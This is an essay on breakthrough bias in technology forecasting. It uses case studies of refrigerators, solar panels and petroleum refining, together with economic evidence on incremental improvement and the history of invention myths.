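# Breakthrough bias: how technology forecasts overrate new inventions and underrate steady improvement

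## What is breakthrough bias, and how can it be recognised?

Breakthrough bias is the tendency to expect progress from discrete new inventions and to underrate the cumulative refinement of existing technology. A forecaster with this bias, asked how people will keep food cold in twenty years, pictures a new kind of refrigerator and gives little thought to how much the ordinary kind will improve. The opposite tendency, incumbent bias, is to trust refinement of the existing technology and miss the technology that replaces it. Both are hypotheses about how people forecast. There are famous bad predictions of both kinds, so determining whether forecasters lean one way requires some care.

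Hargadon, in *The Breakthrough Bias*, uses the term more broadly, to describe a bias in what organisations, policymakers and the public pursue and fund as well as in what they anticipate. Funding is worth distinguishing from forecasting, though, because a government can spend too much on laboratories even when its forecasts are sound, and only a forecast can be checked against later events.

Breakthrough bias is close to a better-known idea, Amara's law, named after the policy analyst Roy Amara. It holds that people overestimate a technology's short-run effect and underestimate its long-run effect. Amara's law concerns the timing of one technology's effects, whereas breakthrough bias concerns the competition between two technologies. The two may share a cause. Digitopoly's *Amara's Law* (2026) attributes part of the error Amara described to people overlooking how consequences compound, and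 small yearly improvements compound too.

### The terms, in a kitchen

GE (2014) announced in February that its researchers had frozen water with magnets. Most refrigerators still use a compressor to drive a chemical refrigerant, as GE's first commercial model did in 1927. The new system pumped a water-based fluid past magnets and used the magnetocaloric effect, in which certain metals warm near a magnet and cool away from it. GE projected that the system would be 20 percent more efficient than current technology and could be in people's kitchens "by the end of the decade".

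The compressor refrigerator is the incumbent, the technology in use, and the magnetic refrigerator is the challenger, the technology forecast to replace it. The challenger is a breakthrough in the sense that it uses a new working principle. An incremental improvement raises performance or lowers cost while keeping the basic design and working principle the same. Smarter House's *Food Storage* lists the ones that mattered for refrigerators: more insulation, tighter door seals, larger coils, better controls, and improved compressors and motors. None of these would make news, but according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Energy Efficiency*, a typical new refrigerator uses a quarter of the energy of a 1973 model, has 20 percent more storage, and costs half as much at retail.

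New American efficiency standards took effect in the autumn of 2014, a few months after GE's announcement, and cut energy use by 25 percent for the most common types of refrigerator. The change was known in advance. According to NRDC's *New Refrigerator Standards the "Coolest Yet"*, manufacturers and other groups had jointly recommended the standards to the government in 2010. If GE's 20 percent saving was measured against an ordinary refrigerator that only just met the old rules, the magnetic one would use 80 percent as much energy as that refrigerator, and the next ordinary model would use 75 percent. If GE had already measured its system against models built to the new standard, the magnetic refrigerator would still use less energy than they do. "Current refrigeration technology" could mean either baseline, so it is unclear which refrigerator would be more efficient.

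The personal computer is the familiar example of incumbent bias. Rosenberg, in *Uncertainty and Technological Change*, recalls that makers of mainframes, the room-sized machines used by large organisations, looked down on the PC when it emerged, and that it was fashionable to call it a "hacker's toy" with no real prospects in business. The National Research Council's *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010) calls a similar error "evolutionary bias" and attributes it to relying only on historical data, which leads forecasters to overemphasise gradual innovation and leaves them open to surprise.

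### The moving target

A moving target is an incumbent that keeps improving while the challenger is in development. Some arithmetic shows why this matters so much.

Suppose a challenger is due in ten years and will cost 30 percent less than the incumbent costs today. If the incumbent now costs 1.00, the challenger will cost 0.70. But if the incumbent gets 4 percent cheaper every year, after ten years it will cost 0.96^10, or about 0.66. The challenger will therefore be more expensive at launch, even if it arrives on time and at the predicted cost. A forecaster who expected it to win would have compared the challenger's future cost with the incumbent's present cost.

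However, the result is quite sensitive to the incumbent's rate of improvement and the challenger's arrival date. At 3 percent a year, the incumbent would have fallen only to about 0.74, and the challenger would have won. The break-even rate is roughly 3.5 percent. But if the challenger comes two years late, even an incumbent improving by 3 percent a year reaches the challenger's level first, since 0.97^12 is about 0.69. To call this contest correctly ten years ahead, a forecaster needs to predict the incumbent's rate of improvement to within a percentage point or so and the challenger's arrival to within a couple of years, and few people can claim that precision.

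The calculation also leaves out the challenger's improvement after launch, which is the mistake the mainframe makers made. Rosenberg stresses that new technologies typically start out very primitive and get most of their usefulness from later engineering. If the challenger enters at 0.70 and then falls by 6 percent a year, against the incumbent's 4 percent, it takes the lead in the third year, provided enough customers buy it in the meantime to keep the engineering work going.

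The incumbent's 4 percent rate isn't fixed either. Firms may work harder on an old product once a new one threatens it, a response known as the sailing-ship effect. Rosenberg notes that some of the greatest improvements in wooden sailing ships came between 1850 and 1880, just after the iron-hulled steamship appeared, and that labour-saving machinery cut crew requirements by two-thirds. If that is typical, even a forecaster who extrapolates the incumbent's past rate will underestimate its improvement. But Rosenberg allows that the timing may have been coincidence, and the statistics are in dispute. De Liso, Arima and Filatrella (2023) found support for the effect in the competition between sail and steam, where the only earlier quantitative study had found none.

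Solar panels are a real example of a moving target. In the late 2000s, the challenger to crystalline silicon panels was thin-film panels, which use a thin layer of light-absorbing material instead of slices of silicon. Then silicon panels got cheaper, and *Despite multiple challenges, the maturing thin-film PV sector* (2010) describes most thin-film firms as "completely unprepared". In its figures for the third quarter of 2009, a Chinese silicon panel with 14 percent efficiency cost $2.25 per watt. A thin-film panel with 6 percent efficiency needs more space, mounting and wiring for the same output, so to compete it would have had to sell for $1.32 per watt, which was at or below cost for most producers.

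### Three mistakes that look alike

Three different mistakes can lead a forecast to predict a takeover that never happens, so a failed forecast alone doesn't establish breakthrough bias. The arithmetic above can be used to tell the three mistakes apart.

The forecaster may have overrated the challenger. It was forecast to cost 0.70 but ends up costing 1.10, or it never works. This is over-optimism about an invention, and it would make the forecast wrong even if the incumbent had not improved.

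The forecaster may instead have underrated the incumbent, and only this error is breakthrough bias in the strict sense. For example, the challenger may cost 0.70, as forecast, while the incumbent, which was expected to stay near 1.00, has fallen to 0.66.

Both technologies may also develop as expected while the conditions around them change. A fuel-saving engine is worth less when fuel is cheap, so fuel prices matter in the case of the propfan, an aircraft engine of the 1980s. The challenger's own success can also change conditions. *Why Solar Will Need to Cost 25¢/Watt by 2050* argues that the cost at which solar power is competitive changes as its share of the electricity mix grows.

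The horse shows why these should not be confused. People on both sides of the argument over railways expected trains to replace horses. *The manifold problems of technology forecasting* recounts that the number of horses in Britain instead kept rising until 1905, because railways brought more goods, which had to be carried to the station. Forecasters had misjudged demand by treating railways as a substitute for horses when they were a complement. The error resembles breakthrough bias because an old technology outlasted forecasts of its end, but nobody had improved the horse.

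Other cases are mixed. *Failed technology management* (Van der Duin, Trott and Ortt, 2024) describes "future technology myopia", in which developers fix on one technology and, by the time it is ready, the problem has gone away or been solved by other means. Its example is the flying car as a cure for congestion. Focus group participants pointed out that the automation flying cars require would probably solve many congestion problems if engineers put it into ordinary cars. Overlooking that improvement to an existing technology would be breakthrough bias. If congestion faded because people moved out of cities, the error would be a misjudgement of outside conditions.

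A fall in the price of silicon solar panels may also have several causes, such as better manufacturing, cheaper raw silicon or sellers accepting thinner margins. Only better manufacturing is refinement, and price figures alone are not enough to separate it from the other two.

### The problem of grain

Whether an advance looks like a leap or a series of steps depends on how closely one looks. A GE researcher spoke of "the next refrigeration revolution", and from a distance the magnetic refrigerator does look like one. But the team took five years to achieve 2 degrees Fahrenheit of cooling, and reached 80 degrees only after finding better alloys and arranging its magnets in 50 stages, each of which lowers the temperature slightly. Conventional refrigerators also improved gradually, and by 2014 they used a quarter of the energy they had used in 1973. Someone who saw only the 1973 and 2014 machines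 would suspect a new invention, while an engineer at the factory would remember smaller improvements, such as better door seals.

Change can also look more gradual from a distance. Field (1994) observes in *French Optical Telegraphy, 1793-1855* that technology's contribution to growth is fairly stable in the aggregate, while change within single sectors is often highly discontinuous, with decades of little movement and then a break. Averaging over many industries hides these jumps, while comparing two distant dates within one industry can make small steps look like a jump, so a writer can usually find a scale that supports their thesis.

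Levinthal (1998), in *The Slow Pace of Rapid Technological Change*, partly reconciles gradual and abrupt technological change using an idea from evolutionary biology. In his account, the critical event is usually the application of an existing technology to a new domain, which he likens to the formation of a new species. The technology itself hardly changes at that moment, but it seems to arrive suddenly because it comes under new selection pressures.

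The word "breakthrough" has a related ambiguity. It can mean a change of working principle or basic design, or a single step far larger than those around it. An invention often meets one definition but not the other. GE's refrigerator had a new principle but a projected gain of only 20 percent. Rosenberg describes how time-division multiplexing, a way of interleaving many signals, let an existing pair of telephone wires carry 24 or more voice channels instead of one. This is a breakthrough if the word means a large jump, but a refinement of the copper wire if it means a new principle. Multiplexing could also be considered a new principle for the equipment at each end, in which case the classification again depends on the grain of the analysis.

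This ambiguity weakens one of Hargadon's main arguments. He suggests that the biggest breakthroughs may come from incremental improvement, and points out that the steam engine was almost a century old when James Watt set about making it more efficient. Hargadon uses "breakthrough" here to mean a large impact, but a reader who reserves the word for new principles can accept the same history and answer that the steam engine was the breakthrough and Watt refined it. Rosenberg's definition makes the argument even harder to settle, because he defines a breakthrough innovation as one that sets up a new framework for incremental innovations. If the two are complements in that way, there may be no meaningful way to divide the credit between them.

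The "new principle" sense of "breakthrough" is more useful for testing forecasts because it distinguishes the challenger from the incumbent before anyone knows how large the gains will be.

### What a fair test needs

A test for breakthrough bias has to start from a forecast with a date. Hargadon forecast that all-electric cars would reach roughly 3 percent of the market by 2020 with business as usual, and 10 percent with the most aggressive policies. This can be tested because it gives a year, a quantity and a condition. He also expected solar power's contribution to stay similarly low "over the next several decades", which is harder to test because it doesn't specify a year.

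The forecast must also state what it assumes about the incumbent. Without that baseline, nobody can tell whether a forecast underrated the incumbent or overrated the challenger. GE's figure of 20 percent over "current refrigeration technology", for example, leaves the baseline vague. Ideally, the forecaster also gives odds. *How predictable is technological progress?* (2015) derives how large forecast errors should be at different time horizons, tests this against historical data, and uses the result to estimate how likely one technology is to overtake another.

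Recognising the bias also requires knowing how both technologies turned out, on the measure the forecast used. An analyst at Lux Research, quoted in pv magazine's *Crystalline silicon technology has the solar edge*, expected CIGS, a type of thin-film panel, to become more profitable than crystalline silicon by 2013. The U.S. Department of Energy's *SunShot Vision Study* (2012) put crystalline silicon at about 85 percent of the market. That figure doesn't show whether the forecast was wrong, because the forecast was about profit in 2013, not market share in 2012.

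The hardest requirement to meet is that cases are not chosen because their forecasts failed. A collection of challengers that never arrived will make breakthrough bias look universal. Rosenberg's collection is biased in the opposite direction. He says that his evidence is anecdotal and that he chose it to include many of the most important innovations of the twentieth century. Among inventions that succeeded, the memorable forecasts are naturally those that underrated them. The National Research Council recommends that forecasting systems preserve their old predictions so that people can measure their accuracy. Comparisons of many forecasts with their outcomes depend on such records.

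Even a clean sample is evidence of bias only if the errors are mostly in one direction. Forecasters who underestimate the incumbent's improvement in half the cases and overestimate it in the other half are inaccurate but not biased.

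## How much technical progress comes from small improvements?

Two kinds of evidence suggest that small improvements contribute a lot to technical progress, which would make underrating them a serious forecasting mistake. Economists have estimated the contribution from the records of individual factories and from the growth and decline of firms across the American economy, though "improvement" means something slightly different in each.

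### Rayon and petrol

*The Sources of Increased Efficiency* (Hollander, 1965) uses thirty years of detailed cost records from DuPont's rayon plants to estimate separately how much technical change and economies of scale contributed to productivity gains. DuPont gave Hollander free access to the records and to the staff who could explain them. Hollander traced a very high proportion of the gains to technical change. According to *Informal Thinkering* (Tremblay, 1998), the study is one of two classics showing that the combined gains from minor changes can exceed those from introducing capital-intensive ones.

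However, an expensive machine may work exactly like the one it replaces, so sorting changes by expense doesn't reliably separate refinements from new working principles. The cost records of a rayon plant also begin after rayon's invention, so they allow comparisons between changes to the process, but not between those changes and the original invention.

The other classic study, *Invention and Innovation in the Petroleum Refining Industry* (Enos, 1962), does start with the inventions. It traces the history of cracking, which splits the large molecules in heavy oil into smaller ones suitable for petrol. The Burton process, used commercially from 1913, cracked oil with heat and pressure in a vessel that workers had to shut down every day or so for cleaning. In the early 1920s several companies introduced continuous versions, including Tube and Tank. The Houdry process of 1936 added a catalyst,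 a substance that speeds up a reaction. In the Fluid process of 1942, the catalyst was a powder that flowed like a liquid.

Enos divides the history of each process into two phases. The alpha phase runs from the invention to the first commercial plant. The beta phase covers later improvements from larger units, advances borrowed from other industries, and greater skill in running the plant. The figures below compare the inputs each process needed to supply petrol for the same amount of transport, with the Houdry process at the end of its alpha phase set to 100.

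| Process | Labour | Fuel | Raw material | Capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burton, at launch (1913) | 1190 | 993 | 209 | 244 |
| Burton, improved (1922) | 194 | 538 | 129 | 189 |
| Tube and Tank, at launch (1922) | 262 | 434 | 138 | 130 |
| Tube and Tank, improved (1938) | 94 | 310 | 80 | 70 |
| Houdry, early (1938) | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Fluid, at launch (1942) | 17 | 228 | 74 | 62 |
| Fluid, improved (1955) | 8.5 | 76 | 54 | 93 |

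Refiners cut the Burton process's labour requirement by 84 percent in nine years. At launch, the Tube and Tank process that replaced it needed 35 percent more labour and slightly more raw material than the improved Burton process. In 1938, the Houdry process likewise needed more labour, raw material and capital than the improved Tube and Tank process. Enos concludes that improving a process appears to have saved more inputs than replacing it with a better one.

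The newer processes still replaced the older ones. Tube and Tank used less fuel and capital than Burton, and the owner of the Burton patents licensed them sparingly, which gave other refiners a reason to develop alternatives. Houdry used about a third as much fuel as Tube and Tank. Catalytic cracking also made better petrol, when engine designers were coming to value it.

How much of the gain came from improvement depends on how it is measured. Between 1913 and 1955, the labour needed for every 100,000 ton-miles of transport fell from 56 hours to 0.4. Measured in hours saved, improvement accounts for 55.2 of the 55.6, or 99 percent, mostly because the early Burton plants used so much labour. If every halving counts equally, whether from 56 hours to 28 or from 0.8 to 0.4, the share falls to about 72 percent. Both calculations attribute the whole drop between the early Houdry plants and the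 first Fluid plant to replacement, because Enos has no figures for how much refiners improved Houdry in between.

There are other reasons for caution. *Factors Affecting US Petroleum Refining* (1973) credits economies of size with much of the rise in refinery productivity after the Second World War. A larger unit that works on the same principle is still an incremental improvement, but it depends on a market large enough to absorb its output as well as on engineering. An advance borrowed from another industry may have been a breakthrough there. Enos also chose his processes because they were very successful, so his figures describe what happens to inventions that catch on, while a forecaster doesn't know whether a new invention will.

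The boundary between the phases is also a matter of judgement, and Enos calls his division arbitrary. For example, he lists the use of gas instead of a chain of moving buckets to lift catalyst between vessels as a separate innovation, but someone else might call it a refinement. If only the move from heat and pressure to catalysts counts as a change of working principle, then Tube and Tank was a refinement of Burton. On that reading, refinement cut the labour needed for thermal cracking by 92 percent in 25 years. The early catalytic plants needed slightly more labour than the best thermal ones.

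### Improvements that nobody records

Tremblay studied nine pulp and paper mills in Canada and India. He spent five to ten working days at each mill, interviewed managers and technical staff, and collected five to seven years of production and financial records. Large, intermittent changes explained little of the difference in performance between mills. Continuing small investments mattered much more, and so did steady improvements that the mills never recorded as capital spending.

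This doesn't quite show that the large changes mattered little. In this industry they usually come from machinery suppliers, who can sell to any mill. If every mill bought much the same machine, it could raise productivity everywhere without explaining any of the difference between mills. Tremblay also found that the small investments were often linked to the large ones. Some may have been made to get a new machine working properly.

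Tremblay quotes a 1982 explanation by Nathan Rosenberg that fits the unrecorded improvements. Rosenberg argued that people directly involved in production find many ways to raise productivity, "often individually small but cumulatively very large". Firms don't usually recognise this work as research and development, and they give it no separate budget, which Rosenberg suggested may be why others ignore it. An operator who learns to run a digester with fewer stoppages raises the mill's output, but an economist who counts research budgets or patents won't record the improvement.

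Rosenberg's explanation is plausible, but if it is right, the size of these gains is hard to check. Small improvements may not account for all the productivity growth that the records leave unexplained. Some of it could equally come from better-educated workers, fuller use of existing capacity, or errors in the data. Tremblay visited each mill and asked what people had changed, which is slow but identifies the improvements directly.

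### An estimate for the whole economy

*How Destructive is Innovation?* (Garcia-Macia, Hsieh and Klenow, 2016) infers the sources of US productivity growth from census records of employment at private nonfarm firms between 1983 and 2013. It distinguishes three sources. A firm can improve a product it already makes. It can take over a rival's product by making a better version, which economists call creative destruction. Or it can create a new variety, a product that doesn't replace an existing one.

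The records show how many people each firm employed but not what it invented, so the inference depends on a model. In the model, a firm with a better product sells more of it and hires more people. A firm that improves its own product usually grows modestly, and firms that don't improve shrink somewhat as wages rise. Creative destruction causes larger swings in employment, because one firm takes over a whole product from another.

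Neither source alone fits the data. If creative destruction were the only source, large firms would hardly ever close. In the simplest version of the model, a firm with n products closes only when rivals take all n, so its chance of closing is a one-product firm's chance raised to the power n. Large firms in the data were about 16 times the size of small ones, which implies a closure rate of practically zero. But about 6 percent of large firms closed each year, against 8 percent of small ones. If firms only ever improved their own products, none would close, and in the authors' simulation none would lose more than about a quarter of its jobs in five years. In the data, many firms closed and many lost a larger share of their jobs than that. The authors simulated an economy with all three sources and looked for the mixture that best reproduced the real pattern of hiring, job losses, closures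 and new firms.

The contribution of each source depends on how often it occurs and how much it raises quality. For 1983 to 1993, the model implies that in a typical five-year period the existing maker improved about 69 percent of products and a rival improved the other 31 percent. The average improvement was 7.5 percent in both cases. Own-product improvement therefore contributes roughly 0.69 × (1.075³ − 1), or 0.17, and creative destruction 0.31 × (1.075³ − 1), or 0.08. The cube reflects an assumption about how readily customers switch between products. After adding new varieties and converting to yearly growth, the authors arrive at these shares of productivity growth:

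| Source of growth | 1983–1993 | 1993–2003 | 2003–2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms improving their own products | 59.1% | 63.5% | 72.7% |
| Creative destruction | 27.5% | 27.9% | 22.7% |
| New varieties | 13.4% | 8.6% | 4.6% |

The share in the top row rose because the other sources of growth shrank, not because firms became better at improving their products. Such improvements added 0.98 percentage points a year to productivity growth in the first decade and 0.96 in the last. In a 2015 draft that used manufacturing data from 1963 to 2002, Garcia-Macia and colleagues had also found that most growth seemed to come from improvements to existing products.

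These figures mainly show who makes the improvements, not how radical the improvements are, so they are weaker evidence for refinement than they look. An incumbent in this study is a firm at least five years old, not a technology. If GE had replaced its compressor refrigerators with magnetic ones, the model would have counted that as a firm improving its own product, even though the working principle had changed completely. Garcia-Macia and colleagues cite the Boeing 777 as an example of own-product improvement over the 747, although it was a new aircraft. Conversely, a rival that wins customers with a slightly better version of an old product counts as creative destruction.

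The estimate also doesn't show how large the steps are, because the model assumes that own-product improvements and creative destruction raise quality by the same average amount. Own-product improvement gets the larger share only because it happens more often. Jobs are also an imperfect guide to innovation. When the authors used productivity to calculate what job changes in manufacturing should have been, the share of job creation at firms growing less than threefold fell from 50 percent to 32 percent. That weakens the case for own-product improvement, which relies on such firms being common. But the estimate may also err in the other direction. For 2003 to 2013, these firms account for only 21 percent of job creation in the fitted model, compared with 36 percent in the real data, so the model may overstate the role of creative destruction.

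### The case for major inventions

Joel Mokyr, an economic historian, made the best-known argument for the importance of major inventions in *The Lever of Riches* (1990). He distinguishes macroinventions, radical new ideas without clear precedent, from microinventions, the small steps that improve and adapt techniques already in use. Mokyr accepts that microinventions produce most productivity gains, but he argues that they would run into diminishing returns if an occasional macroinvention didn't give people something new to improve. His argument is therefore consistent with everything that Hollander and Enos found.

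Economists make a related argument about general-purpose technologies, such as electricity and the computer. These spread through many industries, keep improving, and lead to new inventions in the industries that use them. When a paper mill installs a more efficient electric motor, the gain looks like a small improvement, but it depended on electrification. A study of one mill or one firm will tend to miss that dependence.

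In *Measuring Technological Innovation over the Long Run* (2021), Bryan Kelly, Dimitris Papanikolaou, Amit Seru and Matt Taddy tried to identify breakthroughs directly by comparing the wording of American patents going back to the nineteenth century. A patent scores highly if its text differs from earlier patents but resembles later ones, and the highest-scoring patents count as breakthroughs. Productivity tended to grow faster after periods with more breakthroughs.

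This is useful evidence against the view that progress is a smooth accumulation of small steps, but it doesn't show how much the breakthroughs themselves contributed. A patent scores highly partly because many later inventors worked on similar things. The productivity growth that follows may come from the first patent, from the later ones, or from unpatented changes on the shop floor. The method also wouldn't classify an equally original idea as a breakthrough if it attracted no follow-up work.

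Studies of innovation in general are even harder to use here. Baily (1985) concluded that a shortage of innovation was an important part of the explanation for America's productivity slowdown, although structural shocks also held back growth. But according to Baily, a project to improve production is more often a search for a better way to apply existing science than a response to a scientific advance. That shortage could therefore be of refinements, breakthroughs, or both.

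### Do small improvements run out?

The strength of Mokyr's argument depends on whether improvement runs out. Petroleum refining gives it some support, because improvements there seem to have had diminishing returns. Labour per unit of transport fell by about 18 percent a year while refiners were improving the Burton process, and by only about 6 percent a year while they were improving Tube and Tank, which also relied on heat and pressure. However, the Fluid process used a new principle and still improved by only about 5 percent a year after 1942. The Tube and Tank years also include the Depression, when refiners may have had less money to spend on their plants.

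Thermal cracking was still improving when catalytic cracking arrived. According to Enos, work on each process ended when the next one arrived. If refiners had kept improving Tube and Tank, a thermal process, at its previous yearly rate until 1955, it would have needed almost four times as much labour as the catalytic Fluid process and nearly three times as much fuel, but somewhat less raw material and about the same capital after allowing for the rise in construction costs. This extrapolation is generous to thermal cracking, since a barrel of oil yields only so much petrol and savings on raw material must eventually stop. It still suggests that the catalytic principle was important for saving labour and fuel, but much less so for saving raw material and capital.

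The Fluid process also shows how little a major invention may be worth at first. *Evaluation of Improvements in Petroleum Refining Technology* recounts that in 1942 the process was no more profitable to run than existing ones. It used far less labour than early Houdry plants, but more than twice as much fuel. Its potential emerged over the next fifty years through many improvements, none of which, in that account, equalled the original idea of the fluidised bed. Its profits at launch were therefore a poor guide to its eventual value, which also depended on those fifty years of engineering.

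Those later improvements were not all of the same kind. *Technical Progress and Profits*, a history of the Fluid process over sixty years, devotes a separate period to the introduction of zeolites from 1961. Refiners adopted these crystalline materials as catalysts to improve an existing process, but to a catalyst chemist they were a new kind of material. Here again, whether a change counts as an improvement or an invention depends on the grain of the description, which complicates the claim that refinement runs out. A technology can keep improving for decades if people keep finding new materials and components for it, and some of those may be inventions that Mokyr would call radical.

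New inventions also depend on earlier small improvements. The Fraser Institute, a Canadian think tank, argues that incremental innovation often supplies the knowledge and experience behind later, more novel inventions. It makes this argument to defend incremental drug development against policies that would favour breakthroughs, so it is not neutral. But cracking partly fits this pattern. Burton built on earlier work on distilling oil under pressure, and the companies that developed continuous cracking were responding to the limits of his process, although inventors had come up with the basic idea by about 1909.

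When invention and refinement depend on each other, we can't tell from their shares of the gains how much of the progress required each one. Suppose an invention cuts the cost of a product from $100 to $80, and refinement then cuts it to $20. Refinement accounts for $60 of the $80 saved, or 75 percent. Suppose also that without the invention, refining the old technology could have cut the cost only to $70. Then $50 of the savings required the invention. Without refinement, the cost would have stayed at $80, so $60 of the savings required refinement. These amounts add up to $110, more than the $80 saved, because some of the savings required both.

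If people could have refined the old technology as far as 25, the invention was needed for only 5 points. Both cases have the same invention and the same 75 percent share for refinement. They differ only in how far the old technology could have gone, which historical records rarely show. Nobody knows how far thermal cracking could have gone, because refiners largely stopped improving it once they had catalysts.

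## Why do people expect progress to come from great inventions?

Factory and refinery records suggest that small improvements contribute a great deal to progress, and scholars have proposed several reasons why people might overlook them. Victorian Britain made national heroes of its inventors, and scientists later described new technology as starting in the laboratory. Researchers and firms raise money by promising revolutions, newspapers report events more readily than trends, and most people are bad at judging steady growth. There is decent evidence for each claim, but very little of it comes from actual forecasts.

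### The inventor as hero

Admiration for inventors is fairly recent. In *Heroes of Invention* (2007), MacLeod traces its rise in Britain, where people had earlier tended to regard patent holders as cheats. In 1803, the *Gentleman's Magazine* listed the Englishmen who had brought honour to the eighteenth century and included no inventors, according to *Les inventeurs, héros déchus du progrès technique* (Jarrige, 2008), a review of MacLeod's book.

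The turning point came in June 1824, when the prime minister, Lord Liverpool, chaired a public meeting to raise money for a monument to James Watt. A huge marble statue of Watt went up in Westminster Abbey ten years later. The Whigs saw him as a symbol of the industrial middle class's triumph over the old aristocracy, while the Tories used his cult to get closer to manufacturers. Other heroes followed, and some 70,000 people attended when Newcastle unveiled its monument to the railway engineer George Stephenson in 1862.

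Watt's admirers credited him with inventing the steam engine, but he improved an existing one, the Newcomen engine. According to figures in The New Atlantis' *The Most Useful Man Who Ever Lived*, a Watt engine of 1778 did two to four times as much pumping per bushel of coal as a good Newcomen engine. The heroic version of the story leaves out the older engine and so presents a large improvement as an invention.

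Some contemporaries objected. The radical writer Thomas Hodgskin argued that invention was an accumulation of know-how that no individual should claim as his own, but few people listened.

The cult also affected the records that later historians used. *The Pitfalls of Prosopography* (MacLeod and Nuvolari, 2006) examines the 383 inventors born between 1650 and 1850 who appear in the Victorian *Dictionary of National Biography*. It finds practically no correlation between their fields and the fields of British patents from 1751 to 1852. Food and drink made up 6.7 percent of the patents but 1 percent of the inventors, and clothing made up 4.3 percent of the patents but none of the inventors. Scientific and optical instruments, which interested educated readers, made up 2 percent of the patents and 13 percent of the inventors. The dictionary had no entry for Augustus Applegath, who held fifteen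 patents and whose printing machinery transformed newspaper production.

A historian who samples "great inventors" from such a dictionary will therefore inherit its editors' taste for glamorous machinery and miss the changes that people make to a technology while using it. This is good evidence of bias in how people remember the past, but it doesn't show whether that bias affects what they expect of the future. Jarrige suggests, as an interpretation, that the Victorian image still encourages people to look to inventions to solve social crises. But by his account the cult itself faded at the end of the nineteenth century, so on its own it would be a weak explanation for forecasts made a hundred years later.

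### Inventions with more than one inventor

The heroic story implies that the invention would not have happened without the hero. The main evidence against it is simultaneous invention, in which people working independently invent much the same thing at about the same time. The usual example is the telephone. *Two Paths to the Telephone* (Hounshell, 1981) describes how the US Patent Office received papers from both Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray on 14 February 1876.

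In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of 148 such cases. Kelly (2010) quotes them as noting that at least six men claimed to have independently applied electricity to the railway, and asking whether the electric railway wasn't inevitable once railways and electric motors existed. According to AcaWiki's summary of their paper, *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, they thought inventions were inevitable once the preconditions were in place, but couldn't be known in advance.

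The sociologist Robert Merton took the argument further in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963). He proposed that discoveries become "virtually inevitable" when the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough investigators are paying attention to the problem. He noted that scholars had repeatedly rediscovered this idea. In an earlier paper, which *Classics in Historiography of Science* quotes, he claimed that all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples, meaning discoveries made independently by more than one person, so only those made by one person need special explanation. Merton still had a place for genius, and thought of a great scientist as someone who alone makes many discoveries that would otherwise have taken many people. Others independently made at least 32 of the physicist Lord Kelvin's discoveries.

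*The Myth of the Sole Inventor*, by the legal scholar Mark Lemley, claims that two or more independent teams invented almost all significant new technologies at nearly the same time. This is a problem for a patent system meant to reward inventions nobody else would have made. John Howells and Ron Katznelson reply in *A Critique of Mark Lemley’s “The Myth of the Sole Inventor”* (IPWatchdog, 2011) that he has the facts wrong on several famous cases, including Edison, the Wright brothers and Watt.

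A more general objection, which Clancy raises in *How common is independent discovery?*, is that a list of examples shows that simultaneous discovery is possible but not how often it happens. Structural biologists deposit their protein models in a database before publishing, so researchers could check how often separate teams had been working on closely related proteins. They found that it happened 2.9 percent of the time. Formal disputes between American patent applicants over who invented something first imply that simultaneous invention is rarer still, at only about 0.02 percent.

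Important inventions seem more likely than others to attract several attempts. In *How Common Is Multiple Invention?*, Potter (2025) examined about 190 major inventions from 1800 to 1970 and found more than one plausible attempt for 105 of them, and more than one success or near-success for 72. A likely reason is that many people work on a problem when they know it is important, which raises the chance that someone else will solve it. Clancy calculates that if the chance of someone else making a discovery is 2 to 3 percent a year, there is a 54 to 67 percent chance that nobody else makes it within twenty years. At 10 percent a year, that falls to 12 percent.

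The count also depends on what qualifies as the same invention. *Multiple Discovery* (Ione, 1999) defines the phenomenon in terms of "similar" theories or inventions, a word that can be read very broadly. Potter includes the steam turbine, although Carl Gustaf de Laval and Charles Parsons built different types. Independence is also hard to establish, since an inventor may have heard of a rival's work without leaving a record of it.

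Even if simultaneous invention is as common as Lemley says, it is evidence against the importance of the individual inventor, not the importance of the invention. The telephone was just as new with two inventors as it would have been with one. Potter's sample can't be used to measure how much progress comes from refinement either, because the list he started from deliberately excludes incremental inventions. The evidence does suggest that the timing of an invention depends on the technologies it needs, which may have improved gradually. For example, following the progress of electric motors would have helped someone predict the electric railway.

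### The linear model

As inventors lost their heroic status, scientists took their place. Jarrige describes how physicists such as Oliver Lodge tried to separate science from invention and rank research above its applications, and how people began to speak of "applied science" instead of "invention". That ranking is also the first element of the linear model of innovation, in which basic research leads to applied research, then to development, and then to production.

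People usually attribute the model to *Science, the Endless Frontier*, a 1945 report by Vannevar Bush, who had directed American wartime research and wanted the government to pay for basic science in peacetime. Bush called basic research "the pacemaker of technological progress" and wrote that new products and processes rest on new principles, which come from pure science.

*The Linear Model of Innovation* (2006), by the historian Benoît Godin, traces the model's origins and finds only its rudiments in Bush's report. In Godin's account, different groups built the model over half a century. Scientists linked basic to applied research when they asked for public support, industrialists and business schools added development, and economists added production and the spread of new products. Godin attributes much of the model's survival to official statistics. Governments collected figures on research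 under these headings, which made the headings look like real stages.

Scholars disagree about how many people believed in the linear model, the idea that new technology begins with basic science. The historian David Edgerton argued in 2004 that the model "did not exist", meaning that hardly anyone had defended it and later scholars had built it up as something to attack. Vannevar Bush's 1945 report partly supports Edgerton, since arguing for funding basic science is not the same as claiming that every technology begins there.

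But a similar assumption guided some research. In *The Origins of the Basic Inventions Underlying Du Pont's Major Product and Process Innovations*, Mueller (1962) investigated where 25 of the chemical company's innovations came from. He recognised that many small changes might together be important, but he concentrated on new products and major changes because they involve "a basic breakthrough in scientific knowledge" on which later improvements depend.

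Mueller's own figures for cellophane show what this choice leaves out. DuPont acquired the basic process from a French firm, then spent about $24 million on cellophane research and technical development between 1924 and 1950. In 1935, it spent 66 percent of its cellophane research budget on improving the product and the process, and none on fundamental research. A spending breakdown doesn't show how much each kind of work achieved, however. The moisture-proof version made up 80 percent of DuPont's cellophane sales in 1948, but it came out of two years in which the company's entire technical spending on cellophane was about $32,000. Mueller counted that version as a separate innovation, although someone else could reasonably call it an improvement to cellophane.

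Stephen Kline and Nathan Rosenberg proposed the best-known alternative, the chain-linked model, in *An Overview of Innovation* (1986). It puts design, rather than research, at the centre. A firm sees a possible market, produces a design, tests it, redesigns it and sells the result. Engineers who run into trouble at any step go back to an earlier one, and customers' experience informs the next design. When engineers get stuck, they first use existing knowledge and turn to new research only if that isn't enough. Science can still start an innovation directly, as it did with semiconductors, and new instruments help scientists in return.

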